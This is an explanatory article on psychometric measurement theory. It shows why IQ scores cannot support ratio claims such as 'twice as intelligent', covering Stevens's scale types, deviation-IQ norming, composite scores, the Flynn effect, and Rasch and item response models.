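# Do intelligence scores on a normal scale show how many times more capable one mind is than another?

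## What a claim of "twice as intelligent" requires

An intelligence quotient (IQ) is a single number that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tests with that of other people the same age. The tests may involve defining words, doing mental arithmetic or finding the missing piece of a visual pattern. Test makers first give them to a large group of people, the norm sample, and set the scale so that the group's average is 100. Most also set the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15 points. Both numbers are conventions, and similar choices arise when researchers combine an AI system's results on many collections of test problems into one score. Someone has to choose where that scale starts and how large a point is.

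A person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, although the first score is twice the second. The word "quotient" can make the scores look like ratios of intelligence, but it survives from an older formula that divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. *IQ and neuroscience* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) contrasts IQ with length and weight, where four feet is twice two feet and ten pounds is twice five pounds. A change of units is enough to show why the same reasoning fails for IQ.

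### The same two people on three scales

IQ scores are designed to follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve with most people near the average and fewer and fewer further from it. The mean and SD determine the whole curve. About 68% of people score within one SD of the mean (85 to 115 on the usual scale), and about 95% score within two. A person's percentile is the percentage of the group who score lower.

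Because the curve depends only on the mean and the SD, anyone can restate an IQ on a scale with different conventions. Take the distance from 100, divide it by 15 to get the distance in SDs, multiply by the new SD and add the new mean:

new score = new mean + new SD × (IQ − 100) / 15

The table does this for two other scales. One has a mean of 500 and an SD of 100. The other has the usual mean of 100 but an SD of 24, which some IQ tests have used.

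| IQ (mean 100, SD 15) | Distance from the mean, in SDs | Percentile | Score with mean 500, SD 100 | IQ with mean 100, SD 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | −2.00 | 2.3 | 300 | 52 |
| 85 | −1.00 | 15.9 | 400 | 76 |
| 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 500 | 100 |
| 115 | +1.00 | 84.1 | 600 | 124 |
| 130 | +2.00 | 97.7 | 700 | 148 |
| 140 | +2.67 | 99.6 | 767 | 164 |

The ratio between the two people's scores is 140/70, or 2.0, on the usual scale; 767/300, or about 2.6, on the second; and 164/52, or about 3.2, on the third. Each person's answers and place in the norm sample are the same on all three scales.

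A test maker could produce any ratio greater than 1 between these two people's scores, not just these three, by choosing a suitable mean and SD. If c is the scale's mean divided by its SD, the person at 140 is c + 2.67 SDs above the scale's zero and the person at 70 is c − 2 SDs above it, so the ratio of their scores is (c + 2.67)/(c − 2). A scale with a mean of 1,000 and an SD of 15 gives a ratio of 1.07. As c falls towards 2, the ratio grows without limit.

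Each scale puts its zero in a different place. The zero of the 500-point scale lies at an IQ of 25 on the usual scale, and the zero of the scale with an SD of 24 lies at 37.5. IQ 0 on the usual scale is only the point 6.67 SDs below the average, so treating that scale as the proper one would not show that IQ 0 means no intelligence. The normal curve puts about one person in 76 billion below that point, but this rarity doesn't show how much intelligence such a person would have.

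### Scale types and the changes they allow

The standard vocabulary for this problem grew out of a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physicists and psychologists to decide the question, but its members still disagreed widely in their final report of 1940. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were mainly disagreeing about the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed calling any assignment of numbers by a consistent rule a measurement, and then classifying measurements by how much the numbers can be changed without losing the information they carry.

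Stevens arrived at four kinds of scale. Each allows fewer alterations than the one before it, and so its numbers carry more information.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Any one-to-one exchange of labels | Numbers on football players |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
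| Interval | Order and the size of differences | x′ = ax + b, with a positive | Celsius, Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | x′ = ax, with a positive | Length, weight, periods of time |

In the third column, a and b are constants. Multiplying by a changes the size of the unit, as in converting inches to centimetres, and adding b moves the zero. Measurement theorists call such changes permissible transformations, and Stevens gave a short procedure for using them to classify a scale. If one can add a constant to every value without harm, the scale is not a ratio scale. If one can also square or cube the values without harm, it is not an interval scale either.

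Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. An object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out, because the Celsius zero is arbitrary and does not mark an absence of temperature. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86 degrees, a ratio of 1.63. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and on it they are 333 and 303, a ratio of 1.10. Any other scale that starts at absolute zero gives the same ratio, whatever the size of its degrees. The first object is therefore 10% hotter than the second, and it seemed twice as hot only because of where the Celsius scale puts its zero.

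Suppes and Zinnes (1963) turned this into a definition in *Basic Measurement Theory*, a chapter in a handbook of mathematical psychology. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. They applied the definition to temperatures. Suppose yesterday's high was 100 °F and today's is 110 °F. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3 and the ratio is 1.15, so "today's high was 1.10 times yesterday's" is true on one scale and false on the other. Now suppose the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F. The first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Ratios of differences between temperatures are therefore meaningful on an interval scale, even though ratios of temperatures are not, because subtraction removes the constant b and division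 then removes a.

Naming the scale gives the "meaningless" sentence a definite truth value: 140 is twice 70 in IQ points with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. Suppes and Zinnes agreed that a sentence about temperature is also definitely true or false if it specifies Fahrenheit. But that sentence describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units, and no meteorological experiment could show that Fahrenheit is the right choice over Celsius. The IQ sentence is likewise true, but it partly reflects the mean and SD that the test maker chose.

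Not everyone accepts all of Stevens's scheme, in which the scale type determines which statistics a researcher may compute. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives his rule that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same when they switch between equally legitimate representations, such as inches and centimetres. Taken strictly, this rule forbids averages and SDs for ordinal data. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objected to using the scheme to guide the design of statistical software, arguing that this left old criticisms unanswered and ignored decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself granted that "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results. But the dispute over averages doesn't justify dividing one IQ by another, because changing the SD from 15 to 24 changes the ratio from 2.0 to 3.2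 whether or not one accepts Stevens's scheme.

### More able, equally far ahead, twice as able

People confuse three different claims when they compare minds by score. Person A might have an IQ of 130, person B 115 and person C 100.

"A is more able than B" needs only an ordinal scale. Every change of scale considered so far keeps A above B, including the nonlinear change from IQ to percentiles. The claim can still be wrong, because tests have errors and a different test might reverse the order of two close scores.

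The claim that A's lead over B equals B's lead over C requires an interval scale. Both leads are 15 points on the usual scale, 100 on the 500-point scale and 24 on the scale with an SD of 24, so the claim stays true under any change of the form ax + b. It becomes false in percentiles, where A leads B by 13.6 points (97.7 minus 84.1) and B leads C by 34.1. Whether the two leads are really equal therefore depends on whether percentiles describe ability as legitimately as IQ points do. Percentiles are equally legitimate if the only thing the scores record about ability is who is ahead of whom.

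The claim that A is twice as able as B requires a ratio scale. Such a scale needs a way to establish that two ratios of ability are equal, which also brings a true zero, and IQ tests have no way to do this. Weight can be measured on a ratio scale with a balance. If two one-kilogram weights balance a single weight, the single weight is twice as heavy as each of them. Nobody has a comparable procedure for combining the ability of two people with an IQ of 70 and comparing it with that of one person with an IQ of 140. Stevens thought a ratio scale could also be built without physical addition. His example from psychology was the sone scale of loudness, which he and a colleague built by asking listeners to judge the loudness ratios of pairs of tones, though some members of the British committee refused to call the result measurement.

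An interval scale allows one difference to be called twice another, which is easy to mistake for calling one score twice another. A is twice as far above the average as B, since 30 points is twice 15, and the ratio is also 2 on the other two scales (200 against 100, and 48 against 24). Stevens made the equivalent point about time. The year 2000 is not twice the year 1000, because calendar dates have an arbitrary starting year, but one period of time can be double another. If IQ is an interval scale, we can say that A is twice as far above the average as B, but not that A is twice as intelligent.

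### Where psychologists place IQ

Psychologists disagree about the second of the three claims far more than about the third. Some treat IQ as an interval scale, which means that the step from 80 to 90 is the same difference in intelligence as the step from 110 to 120, and that researchers may add, subtract and average scores. Russell Warne, chief scientist at Riot IQ, which sells an IQ test, took this position in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties* (2025), relying on the psychologist Arthur Jensen.

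The two steps in Warne's example are mirror images around 100, so each also covers about 16 percentile points, and a person who thinks that IQ only ranks people could accept that they are equal. The steps from 100 to 110 and from 130 to 140 are both 10 IQ points, but the first moves a person past about 25% of the population and the second past less than 2%. To call these steps equal differences in intelligence, one needs a reason to believe that each IQ point represents the same amount of ability, beyond the fact that test makers convert results to fit a normal curve.

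The other camp holds that IQ scores only rank people. *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, a paper on the statistics of mental tests, describes the scales in use as having "no zero point and no regular unit", so they would be neither interval nor ratio scales. Stevens took a middle position. He listed intelligence scales as examples of ordinal scales but added that they are meant to approximate interval scales.

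Suppes and Zinnes described a case in which an observer can rank the gaps between objects by size but has no unit to measure them. With three objects at 1, 1.5 and 3, if the first two numbers are fixed, the ranking allows the third to be anything above 2. With twenty or more objects, and no gap far larger or smaller than the rest, the numbers can vary only a little, and the scale comes close to an interval scale, which has equal steps. An IQ scale could be shown to have roughly equal steps in this way if somebody could rank gaps in ability, but that first requires evidence that ability has gaps of definite size.

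About the ratio scale there is hardly any dispute. Warne, who defends IQ tests and makes one, wrote that all experts class test scores as either ordinal or interval. He rejected the comparison of 140 with 70 by name, and likewise the idea that a person at 125 is 25% smarter than a person at 100. (On the scale with an SD of 24, the same person would be 40% smarter.)

The notable exception dates from the late 1920s, when the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone announced, in *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*, a discovery about the variability of intelligence that he believed let him locate its absolute zero. He proposed to use this zero to draw a true curve of mental growth and to work out the age at which "test intelligence" begins. A ratio scale would need such a zero. IQ scales do not use Thurstone's, and Stevens, writing some two decades later, saw no need to define what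 zero intelligence would mean.

Stevens thought that the human attributes psychologists measure are usually present in amounts that are large compared with the differences between people. In the same way, everyday temperatures lie so far above absolute zero that a day at 20 °C is only about 3.5% hotter, in kelvins, than a day at 10 °C. If intelligence is like that, and if it has a true zero at all, a person with an IQ of 140 might have only a few per cent more of it than a person with an IQ of 70. IQ scores are as compatible with that small difference as with a doubling.

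## How test answers are turned into a normal curve

The first IQs were quotients. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon had devised a test in Paris to find schoolchildren who needed special classes. They grouped its problems by the age at which the average child could solve them, so a child's answers gave a mental age. When the American psychologist Lewis Terman published his version of the test in 1916, he divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who did as well as the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120.

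Ages have a true zero and equal units, so this was a legitimate ratio, but it was a ratio of ages. A six-year-old who matched the average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. That child was twice as intelligent as the average six-year-old only if average intelligence doubles between six and twelve. By the same method, a six-year-old boy as tall as the average twelve-year-old would have a "height quotient" of 200, but he would be only about 30% taller than the average six-year-old boy.

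The same quotient also stood for different ranks at different ages. In *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, a critical history of the field, Akbay cites figures from the psychologist David Wechsler for a child who stays two SDs below average. The child's quotient rises from 76 at age 6 to 81 at age 10 and 84 at age 14, even though the child's rank among children of the same age doesn't change. Terman knew that units of mental age shrank as children grew, but he kept the quotient because the people who gave the tests knew little statistics.

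The method did not work for adults. Average performance stops rising at some point in the teens. If it stops at 16, an average 40-year-old has a mental age of 16 and an IQ of 40. Test makers avoided this by dividing by a fixed age instead of the adult's real age, but the ages they chose ranged from 14 to 18. An adult with a mental age of 15 would have an IQ of 107 if the fixed age were 14 and 83 if it were 18.

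### From raw score to IQ

Wechsler, chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, gave up mental age. In *The Measurement of Adult Intelligence* (1939) he presented the first intelligence scale made specifically for adults. Its scores, of a kind psychologists call deviation IQs, measured how far a person stood from the average in SDs. Wechsler kept 100 as the average and gave 90 points to a person one "probable error" below it. Half of a normally distributed group falls within one probable error of the average. A probable error is 0.674 SDs, so his choice made the SD 14.8 points, close to the 15 that most tests use now. He picked these values largely because they were convenient and familiar.

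A test maker today starts from the raw score, the count of points a person earned. The next step is to find what share of the norm sample of the same age scored lower, and the last is to look up where that share falls on a normal curve:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the share of test takers who scored lower, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of SDs above the mean at which that share of the area under a normal curve lies to the left. If p is 0.841, for example, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1 and the IQ is 115.

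The table applies the formula to two invented tests of 60 problems each, one with mostly easy problems and one with mostly hard ones.

| Share of age group scoring lower | Raw score on the easy test | Raw score on the hard test | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48 | 12 | 100 |
| 84.1% | 54 | 20 | 115 |
| 97.7% | 57 | 31 | 130 |
| 99.87% | 59 | 45 | 145 |

The person at 145 solved 1.2 times as many problems as the average person on the easy test and 3.75 times as many on the hard test. The gaps between successive raw scores shrink on the easy test (6, 3, 2) and grow on the hard one (8, 11, 14), yet both tests give the same four IQs, 15 points apart. The formula uses the raw score only to find a rank, so nobody's IQ would change if the test maker squared every raw score first.

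Most IQ tests contain several subtests, one for each kind of problem. The test maker norms each subtest separately, then adds up a person's subtest scores and norms the total. A sample *WISC-V Score Report*, from the fifth edition of Wechsler's test for children, shows the results for one child. Each subtest has a mean of 10 and an SD of 3. The child's seven main subtest scores add up to 67, where the average is 70, and this total converts to a full-scale IQ of 97, at the 42nd percentile. The two working-memory scores add up to 14, where the average is 20, so the child averages one SD below the mean on these subtests. The report gives a working-memory score of 82, rather than the 85 this average would suggest.

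### Why a composite is more extreme than its parts

The missing three points come from rescaling, not from a mistake. *Why Are WJ IV Cluster Scores More Extreme Than the Average of Their Parts?* (Schneider, 2016) explains the effect for users of the Woodcock-Johnson IV, a widely used set of ability tests. People who do very well on one subtest usually do less well on some of the others, so high and low scores partly cancel, and averages vary less from person to person than single scores do. The test maker then stretches the averages back to an SD of 15, which moves them further from 100.

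The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. If n subtests each have an SD of 1 and their average correlation is r, the SD of their sum is

√(n + n(n − 1)r)

With ten subtests and an average correlation of 0.5, the SD of the summed scores is √55, or 7.42. A person who scores two SDs above the mean on every subtest has a sum of 20, which is 20/7.42, or 2.7 SDs, above the average sum. This person's overall IQ is therefore 140, even though each subtest score is equivalent to an IQ of 130.

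The answer depends on how closely other people's scores on the subtests are correlated. If the ten subtests were perfectly correlated, the same person would have an IQ of 130, and if they were uncorrelated, 195. The person has solved the same problems in each case, and only the rarity of doing so well on all ten subtests differs. Schneider gives a real example from the Woodcock-Johnson, where a person who scores 70 on all seven tests of general ability gets a composite of about 61, and perhaps 55 if the tests are less closely correlated. Height doesn't work this way, since measuring someone at 5 feet 1 inch seven times gives no reason to think they are really 4 feet 9.

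The composite is more extreme than the separate scores even when all the tests measure the same ability. Schneider takes two tests that each correlate 0.8 with a single latent ability, meaning one that can't be observed directly. If a person scores −2 SDs on one test, the best estimate of their ability is −1.6, because very low scores are often partly bad luck. A second score of −2 supports the first and moves the estimate to −1.95. The composite, which gives the person's position among all the totals in the norm sample, is −2.21. This is further from the average than either score or the best estimate of the ability.

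### Different capacities behind the same IQs

Even if mental capacity were a real quantity with a true zero, and a test ranked people by it without error, their IQs would not give the ratio between two people's capacities. The same IQs could arise if capacity had a mean of 10 units and each further SD of IQ added 2 units, or if each further SD multiplied capacity by 1.5.

| IQ | Capacity in the additive world | Capacity in the multiplicative world |
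|---|---|---|
| 70 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 85 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 115 | 12 | 15 |
| 130 | 14 | 22.5 |
| 145 | 16 | 33.8 |

A person with an IQ of 145 has 1.6 times the capacity of a person with an IQ of 100 in the additive world and about 3.4 times in the multiplicative world. For IQs of 140 and 70, the ratios are about 2.6 and 6.6. People rank in the same order in both worlds, so the norming formula gives each person the same IQ in both. A larger norm sample or better problems would make the ranks more accurate but could not show which world we live in.

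The two worlds also differ in whether equal steps in IQ are equal steps in capacity. In the additive world, going from 100 to 115 adds 2 units, and so does going from 130 to 145. In the multiplicative world, the first step adds 5 units and the second adds more than 11. Many other worlds would fit the same IQs, including one in which everybody's capacity is nearly the same.

### Rarity in the tails

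High IQs can be compared by exact ratios of how many people score above them. On a normal curve, about 1 person in 44 scores above 130, 1 in 740 above 145 and 1 in 31,600 above 160. Scores above 160 are therefore about 43 times as rare as scores above 145, and more than 700 times as rare as scores above 130.

Rarity ratios can have little to do with differences in amount, as height shows. If men's heights follow a normal curve with a mean of 175 cm and an SD of 7 cm, a man of 203 cm is four SDs above the mean. Only 1 man in 31,600 is taller than him, yet he is just 16% taller than average. The rarity ratio for a 15-point step also changes along the scale. Scores above 130 are 7 times as rare as scores above 115, while scores above 160 are 43 times as rare as scores above 145.

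Far from the average, even the number of people at each score is mostly extrapolated. Terman based the statistics of his 1916 test on 905 children. In a group of that size, a normal curve predicts about one person above 145, and the group would have to be 35 times as large to expect one person above 160. Jensen (1998) writes in *The g Factor* that IQs closely follow the normal curve within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, which on the high side is up to an IQ of about 137. An IQ of 160 usually indicates how rare the score would be if the curve kept its shape that far out.

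### Does a bell curve imply equal steps?

Some psychologists argue that the normal curve does more than describe ranks. They start from the assumptions that ability itself is normally distributed in the population, and that a test ranks people correctly and gives normally distributed scores. The only way to convert one normal curve into another while preserving order is to multiply by a positive constant and add a constant. If the assumptions hold, equal steps in IQ would be equal steps in ability, which would make IQ an interval scale.

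The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that ability is normally distributed. The scores cannot confirm this, because test makers choose problems and convert scores in ways that produce a bell shape. Jensen, who defends the assumption, writes that a test maker can produce almost any distribution within broad limits. He explains that the distribution of raw scores depends on how hard the problems are, how strongly success on one correlates with success on another, and how often people guess correctly. Scores bunch near the top when most problems are easy and near the bottom when most are hard. Problems of mixed difficulty with moderate correlations give a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the test maker can remove any remaining irregularity by converting ranks to points on the normal curve.

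Terman's work shows how the assumption of a normal curve entered intelligence testing. He selected problems so that the average child would score 100 at each age, a process Stephen Jay Gould called "careful juggling and elimination" (quoted in New Learning Online's *Gould on the Mismeasure of Man*). The 1916 scores were close to a normal curve, and Terman took this as evidence that intelligence varies continuously, with no sharp line between dull and bright. By the 1937 revision, as Akbay recounts, he and Maud Merrill had changed their minds. They wrote that they could make a scale with equal units only by assuming that intelligence is normally distributed, and that they would already need such a scale to test the assumption. They called this "the old problem of lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". Five years later, the psychologist Quinn McNemar observed that a different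 choice of problems would have produced a different distribution.

Jensen accepts that nobody knows the true distribution of g, the general factor statisticians extract from the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. But he gives four reasons for assuming it is roughly normal, at least between IQs of 70 and 130.

One reason given for fitting scores to a normal curve is that there is no good reason to assume any other shape, and the normal curve is convenient for statistics. That may justify the curve as a convention, but it isn't evidence about ability.

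His strongest reason is the central limit theorem, which states that a sum of many small independent influences tends towards a normal distribution. Many genes and experiences affect intelligence, so if their effects add up, the result should be close to normal. But if each influence raises or lowers capacity by some percentage, the theorem applies to the logarithm of capacity, and capacity itself has a long upper tail, as in the multiplicative world.

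Jensen also argues by analogy with height, brain weight and the number of digits a person can repeat from memory, which all have true zeros, many causes and roughly normal distributions. He admits that the analogy proves nothing, because age at death also has many causes but is strongly lopsided, with most deaths late in life and a long tail of earlier ones.

The remaining reason comes from comparing groups. Suppose one group averages one SD above another on IQ tests. If half of the higher group reaches some level of education, about 16% of the lower group should reach it. If 16% of the higher group reaches a more advanced level, about 2% of the lower group should. The percentage gaps differ, but each corresponds to one SD on a normal curve. Jensen reports that the gap in SDs stays fairly constant across measures like years of schooling and occupational level, and he thinks this could not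 happen unless g were approximately normal.

The constancy is a real finding, because norming a test does not force schooling or jobs to fit the same curve. It shows that one scale can make both groups look normal at once, but not that steps on that scale are equal amounts of capacity, because the share of people above a threshold depends only on how people rank. The percentages for both groups at every level of schooling would be exactly the same in the additive and multiplicative worlds, so Jensen's comparison cannot distinguish between them.

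Akbay takes the circularity as a sign that research on intelligence testing has stagnated. One can reject that conclusion and still accept the narrower point about the curve, as Jensen largely does. He expects that only a theory of what g is will settle the question, because researchers could use it to predict how g should be distributed and then check their scores against that prediction. Until such a theory exists, the normal curve is a reasonable way to report ranks, but the claim that the steps between scores are equal needs other support.

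### Ranking people and measuring change

Norming also removes any change that affects everybody. If every person's capacity doubled overnight, nobody's rank would change. People would solve more problems, but once the test maker drew up new norms, everyone would have the same IQ as before.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in the twentieth century, when people in many countries got better at IQ tests by the equivalent of about three points per decade. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Test makers kept updating their norms, so the average stayed near 100. If the rise continued at that rate, a person who scores 100 today would score about 109 on 30-year-old norms with the same answers.

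Flynn argued in Cato Unbound's *Measuring Two Different Things* that comparing people at one time and comparing generations are different kinds of measurement. At any one time, people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, and a full-scale IQ summarises their place in what he called a "pecking order". Between generations, scores on different subtests changed by different amounts. Americans made huge gains on the Similarities subtest, where people say what two things have in common, and on Raven's matrices, where they find the missing piece of a pattern. Flynn put today's average person at about the 84th percentile of some past generation on these tests, which would be an IQ of 115 on the old norms. Vocabulary scores hardly improved. A single IQ would average these trends and hide what had changed.

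The psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who defended the unity of general intelligence in the same exchange, accused Flynn of confusing absolute with relative scales. Flynn replied that average performance can rise while correlations between subtests stay stable. If everyone improves at classifying things and nobody's vocabulary grows, the same people can still score above others on both. The objection therefore doesn't undermine his distinction, although it leaves open what the gains mean for intelligence as a whole.

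To measure change, Flynn preferred to ask what people can do. A count of the words a person can define starts from zero, so someone who can define 10,000 words knows twice as many as someone who can define 5,000. Flynn did not treat this as a ratio of intelligence. For reading ability he used levels instead of a count, from people who cannot manage a simple children's book to people who can read *War and Peace*. The levels are ordered but not equally spaced, and he called them only a rough substitute for absolute measurement. Unlike IQs, they can be compared across a century. A person with a vocabulary of 500 words could not have read a serious novel in 1900 and cannot read one now, however well or badly everyone else reads.

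## What an ability difference means for the odds of solving a problem

Norming a test turns a person's answers into a rank and discards how hard each problem was. Item response models keep that information. They give the chance that a person will solve a given problem, based on the person's latent ability, θ, and the problem's difficulty, δ. Both are on the same scale, so we can subtract one from the other.

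The simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It works with odds instead of percentages. A person who solves three problems of some kind for every one they fail has odds of 3 to 1, or simply 3, and a 75% chance of success. In the model, the natural logarithm of the odds equals ability minus difficulty:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

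Here p is the chance of success, and both sides are measured in logits. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are 1 and the chance is 50%. A person whose ability is one logit above the problem's difficulty has odds of e, about 2.72, which is a 73% chance, while a person one logit below has a 27% chance.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so statisticians estimate both from a table of right and wrong answers, choosing the values that make those answers most probable. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, thinks most experts would ask for at least 150 answers to each problem. Test takers don't all have to attempt the same problems, as long as some people's answers link the different sets. Once the difficulties are known, a person's θ, unlike an IQ, doesn't depend on how well everyone else did.

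### The same factor on every problem

Suppose person A has more ability than person B. If we subtract B's equation from A's, the difficulty of the problem cancels, which leaves

odds for A / odds for B = e^(θ of A − θ of B)

If A is 2 logits above B, A's odds of solving any given problem are about 7.4 (e²) times B's. This is the best case for a ratio claim about ability. The claim passes Suppes and Zinnes's test of meaningfulness, because adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty leaves the odds unchanged. One could also check it by giving A and B many similar problems and counting their successes and failures.

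Even when the ratio of odds is constant, the ratio of successes varies. The table shows this for a gap of 2 logits on six kinds of problem.

| B's chance of success | A's chance of success | A's successes for each of B's | B's failures for each of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.73% | 7.3 | 1.01 |
| 1% | 6.9% | 6.9 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 45% | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 98.5% | 1.09 | 6.8 |
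| 99% | 99.86% | 1.01 | 7.3 |

Out of a thousand of the hardest problems, B can expect to solve one and A about seven. Out of a thousand easier problems, B can expect to solve 900 and A about 985. So A looks seven times as capable on the hardest problems and 9% more capable on the easier ones, although neither person's ability has changed. The pattern reverses for failures. On the easier problems, B can expect to fail 100 times and A about 15, while on the hardest they fail almost equally often, 999 times for B and about 993 for A.

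Taking the factor of 7.4 itself as the ratio of abilities doesn't avoid this problem, because the ratio depends on how we define ability. *The Five 'S's to Rasch Measurement*, an essay by a practitioner of the method, gives an equivalent form of the Rasch model in which the chance of success is Β / (Β + Δ), where Β is e^θ and Δ is e^δ. If we define ability as Β and difficulty as Δ, A has 7.4 times B's ability. We could just as well define ability as the square of Β and difficulty as the square of Δ, and put square roots in the formula. A would then have 55 times B's ability, with exactly the same chance of solving every problem. The essay makes the related point that e is mathematically convenient, but any other base could replace it.

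### A test scale on which 10 points triple the odds

Some published tests report ability in units of this kind. Woodcock (1998), in *Rasch and the Woodcock Tests*, wrote that he and his colleagues had used the Rasch model since 1970 to calibrate problems for cognitive tests. The Woodcock-Johnson tests report the results on the W scale, which converts logits into larger numbers:

W = 500 + (20 / ln 9) × θ

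One logit is about 9.1 W points. Individual Psychometrics' *Relative Proficiency* explains that this constant produces round percentages. A person whose W score equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 75% if the score is 10 points above the difficulty and 90% if it is 20 points above. Each 10-point increase therefore multiplies the odds of solving the problem by exactly 3.

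If a person has a W score of 550 and the average peer of the same age scores 500, the 50-point lead multiplies the person's odds of solving a problem by 3⁵, or 243. On problems the peer solves 90% of the time, the person succeeds 99.95% of the time, or 1.1 times as often. On problems the peer solves 10% of the time, the person succeeds 96% of the time, almost ten times as often. On problems the person solves 90% of the time, the peer succeeds only 3.6% of the time, so the person succeeds 25 times as often. We can't infer any of these ratios by dividing 550 by 500, because the 500 in the formula is a convention.

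The same test also gives scores with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, like IQ. Riverside Insights' *Woodcock-Johnson IV Score Interpretation Chart* distinguishes these norm-referenced scores from a relative proficiency index, which describes how well a person handles problems suited to their age. The index is usually the person's chance of solving problems that average peers solve 90% of the time. An IQ alone doesn't give this chance, which is 10% for someone 40 W points below their peers.

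Converting between IQ and W scores requires knowing the SD of W scores at a given age. Suppose it were 10 W points for one ability and 20 for another. A lead of 15 IQ points would then triple the odds of solving a problem that tests the first ability and multiply the odds by nine for a problem that tests the second. W scores can also show a gain that all children share, whereas IQs based on new norms would not.

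### Problems with different slopes

The Rasch model assumes that problems differ only in difficulty. On many tests, some problems also separate strong from weak test takers more sharply than others. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each problem a slope, a, which controls how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − δ)

When slopes vary, a lead of 2 units of ability multiplies the odds of solving a problem by e^(2a), where a is the problem's slope. The factor is 2.7 for a slope of 0.5, 7.4 for a slope of 1 and 55 for a slope of 2, so even the ratio of odds depends on the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a statistical model with varying slopes to compute the Epoch Capabilities Index, its single score for each AI model.

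Varying slopes also mean that the harder of two problems for one person can be the easier one for someone else. Suppose two problems both have a difficulty of 0, but the first has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 2. A person with an ability of −1 has a 27% chance of solving the first and a 12% chance of solving the second. For a person with an ability of +1, the chances are 73% and 88%.

On multiple-choice tests, people who don't know an answer can guess it. The three-parameter model accounts for this by setting a minimum chance of success for each problem. Suppose that minimum is 25%, as with four equally tempting answers. On the hardest problems in the earlier table, B's chance then rises from 0.1% to 25.1% and A's from 0.73% to 25.6%, so A goes from being about seven times as likely as B to succeed to being about 2% more likely.

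Supporters of the Rasch model regard its equal slopes as a requirement for good measurement. *The Five ‘S’s to Rasch Measurement* says that a problem's difficulty should be the same whichever group of people is used to estimate it, and that test makers should check this for each new use. Ballou (2009) reports in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement* that test makers who use the model plot the curve for each problem and discard the problems that don't fit. This makes the constant odds ratio more accurate for the problems that remain on the test, but doesn't show that the ratio holds for other problems. A person whose odds are 7.4 times another's on a carefully selected set of vocabulary questions may have a quite different advantage in writing a contract.

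### Stretching the ability scale

Even if all the problems have equal slopes and the Rasch model fits every answer, equal steps in θ might not be equal steps in ability. Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, showed in 1975 that we can replace θ with any increasing function of θ, provided we change the response curve to match. The new model gives each person the same chance of solving each problem as the old model did, so no set of answers could be evidence for one model over the other.

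Three people with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 logits are equally spaced on the logit scale. If we use e^θ instead, where θ is ability in logits, their abilities are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the second step is 2.7 times the first. The response curve changes from the logistic formula to Β / (Β + Δ), where Β is the person's ability and Δ is the problem's difficulty on the new scale. The predictions stay the same, even though the three people are no longer equally spaced.

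Lord also gave a practical example. On one test, harder problems tended to have different slopes from easier ones, and he looked for a new ability scale that would remove this correlation. Apart from a constant multiplier, the scale he found was

ω = −0.27 + 1.1694θ + 0.2252θ² + 0.0286θ³

On the ω scale, the step from θ = 1 to θ = 2 is almost three times as large as the step from θ = −2 to θ = −1. Lord, quoted by Ballou, saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale" as a measure of ability.

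Ballou, an education researcher at Vanderbilt University, thinks many people draw too strong a conclusion from this. If the Rasch model holds exactly, equal steps in θ make up for equal increases in a problem's difficulty. A person who moves from 0 to 1 has the same chance of success as before on problems one logit harder, and so does a person who moves from 1 to 2. In the theory of conjoint measurement, trade-offs of this kind can establish an interval scale. The stretched scale fits the answers equally well, but its differences no longer show the trade-off.

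Even so, he argues, there may be other interval scales of what we would call the same ability. He imagines a firm that rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records the output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the results fit a scale on which worker and machine productivity can be added together. Then an engineer with a stopwatch discovers that output equals the share of time the worker is working multiplied by the share of time the machine is running. If three workers are on task 90%, 60% and 40% of the time, they are equally spaced on the theorist's scale, since each share is 1.5 times the next. On the engineer's scale the gaps are 30 and 20 percentage points. Both scales are correct, but the engineer's measures time and therefore has a true zero, so a worker at 80% is twice as productive as a worker at 40%.

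### Does a hard lesson take more ability than an easy one?

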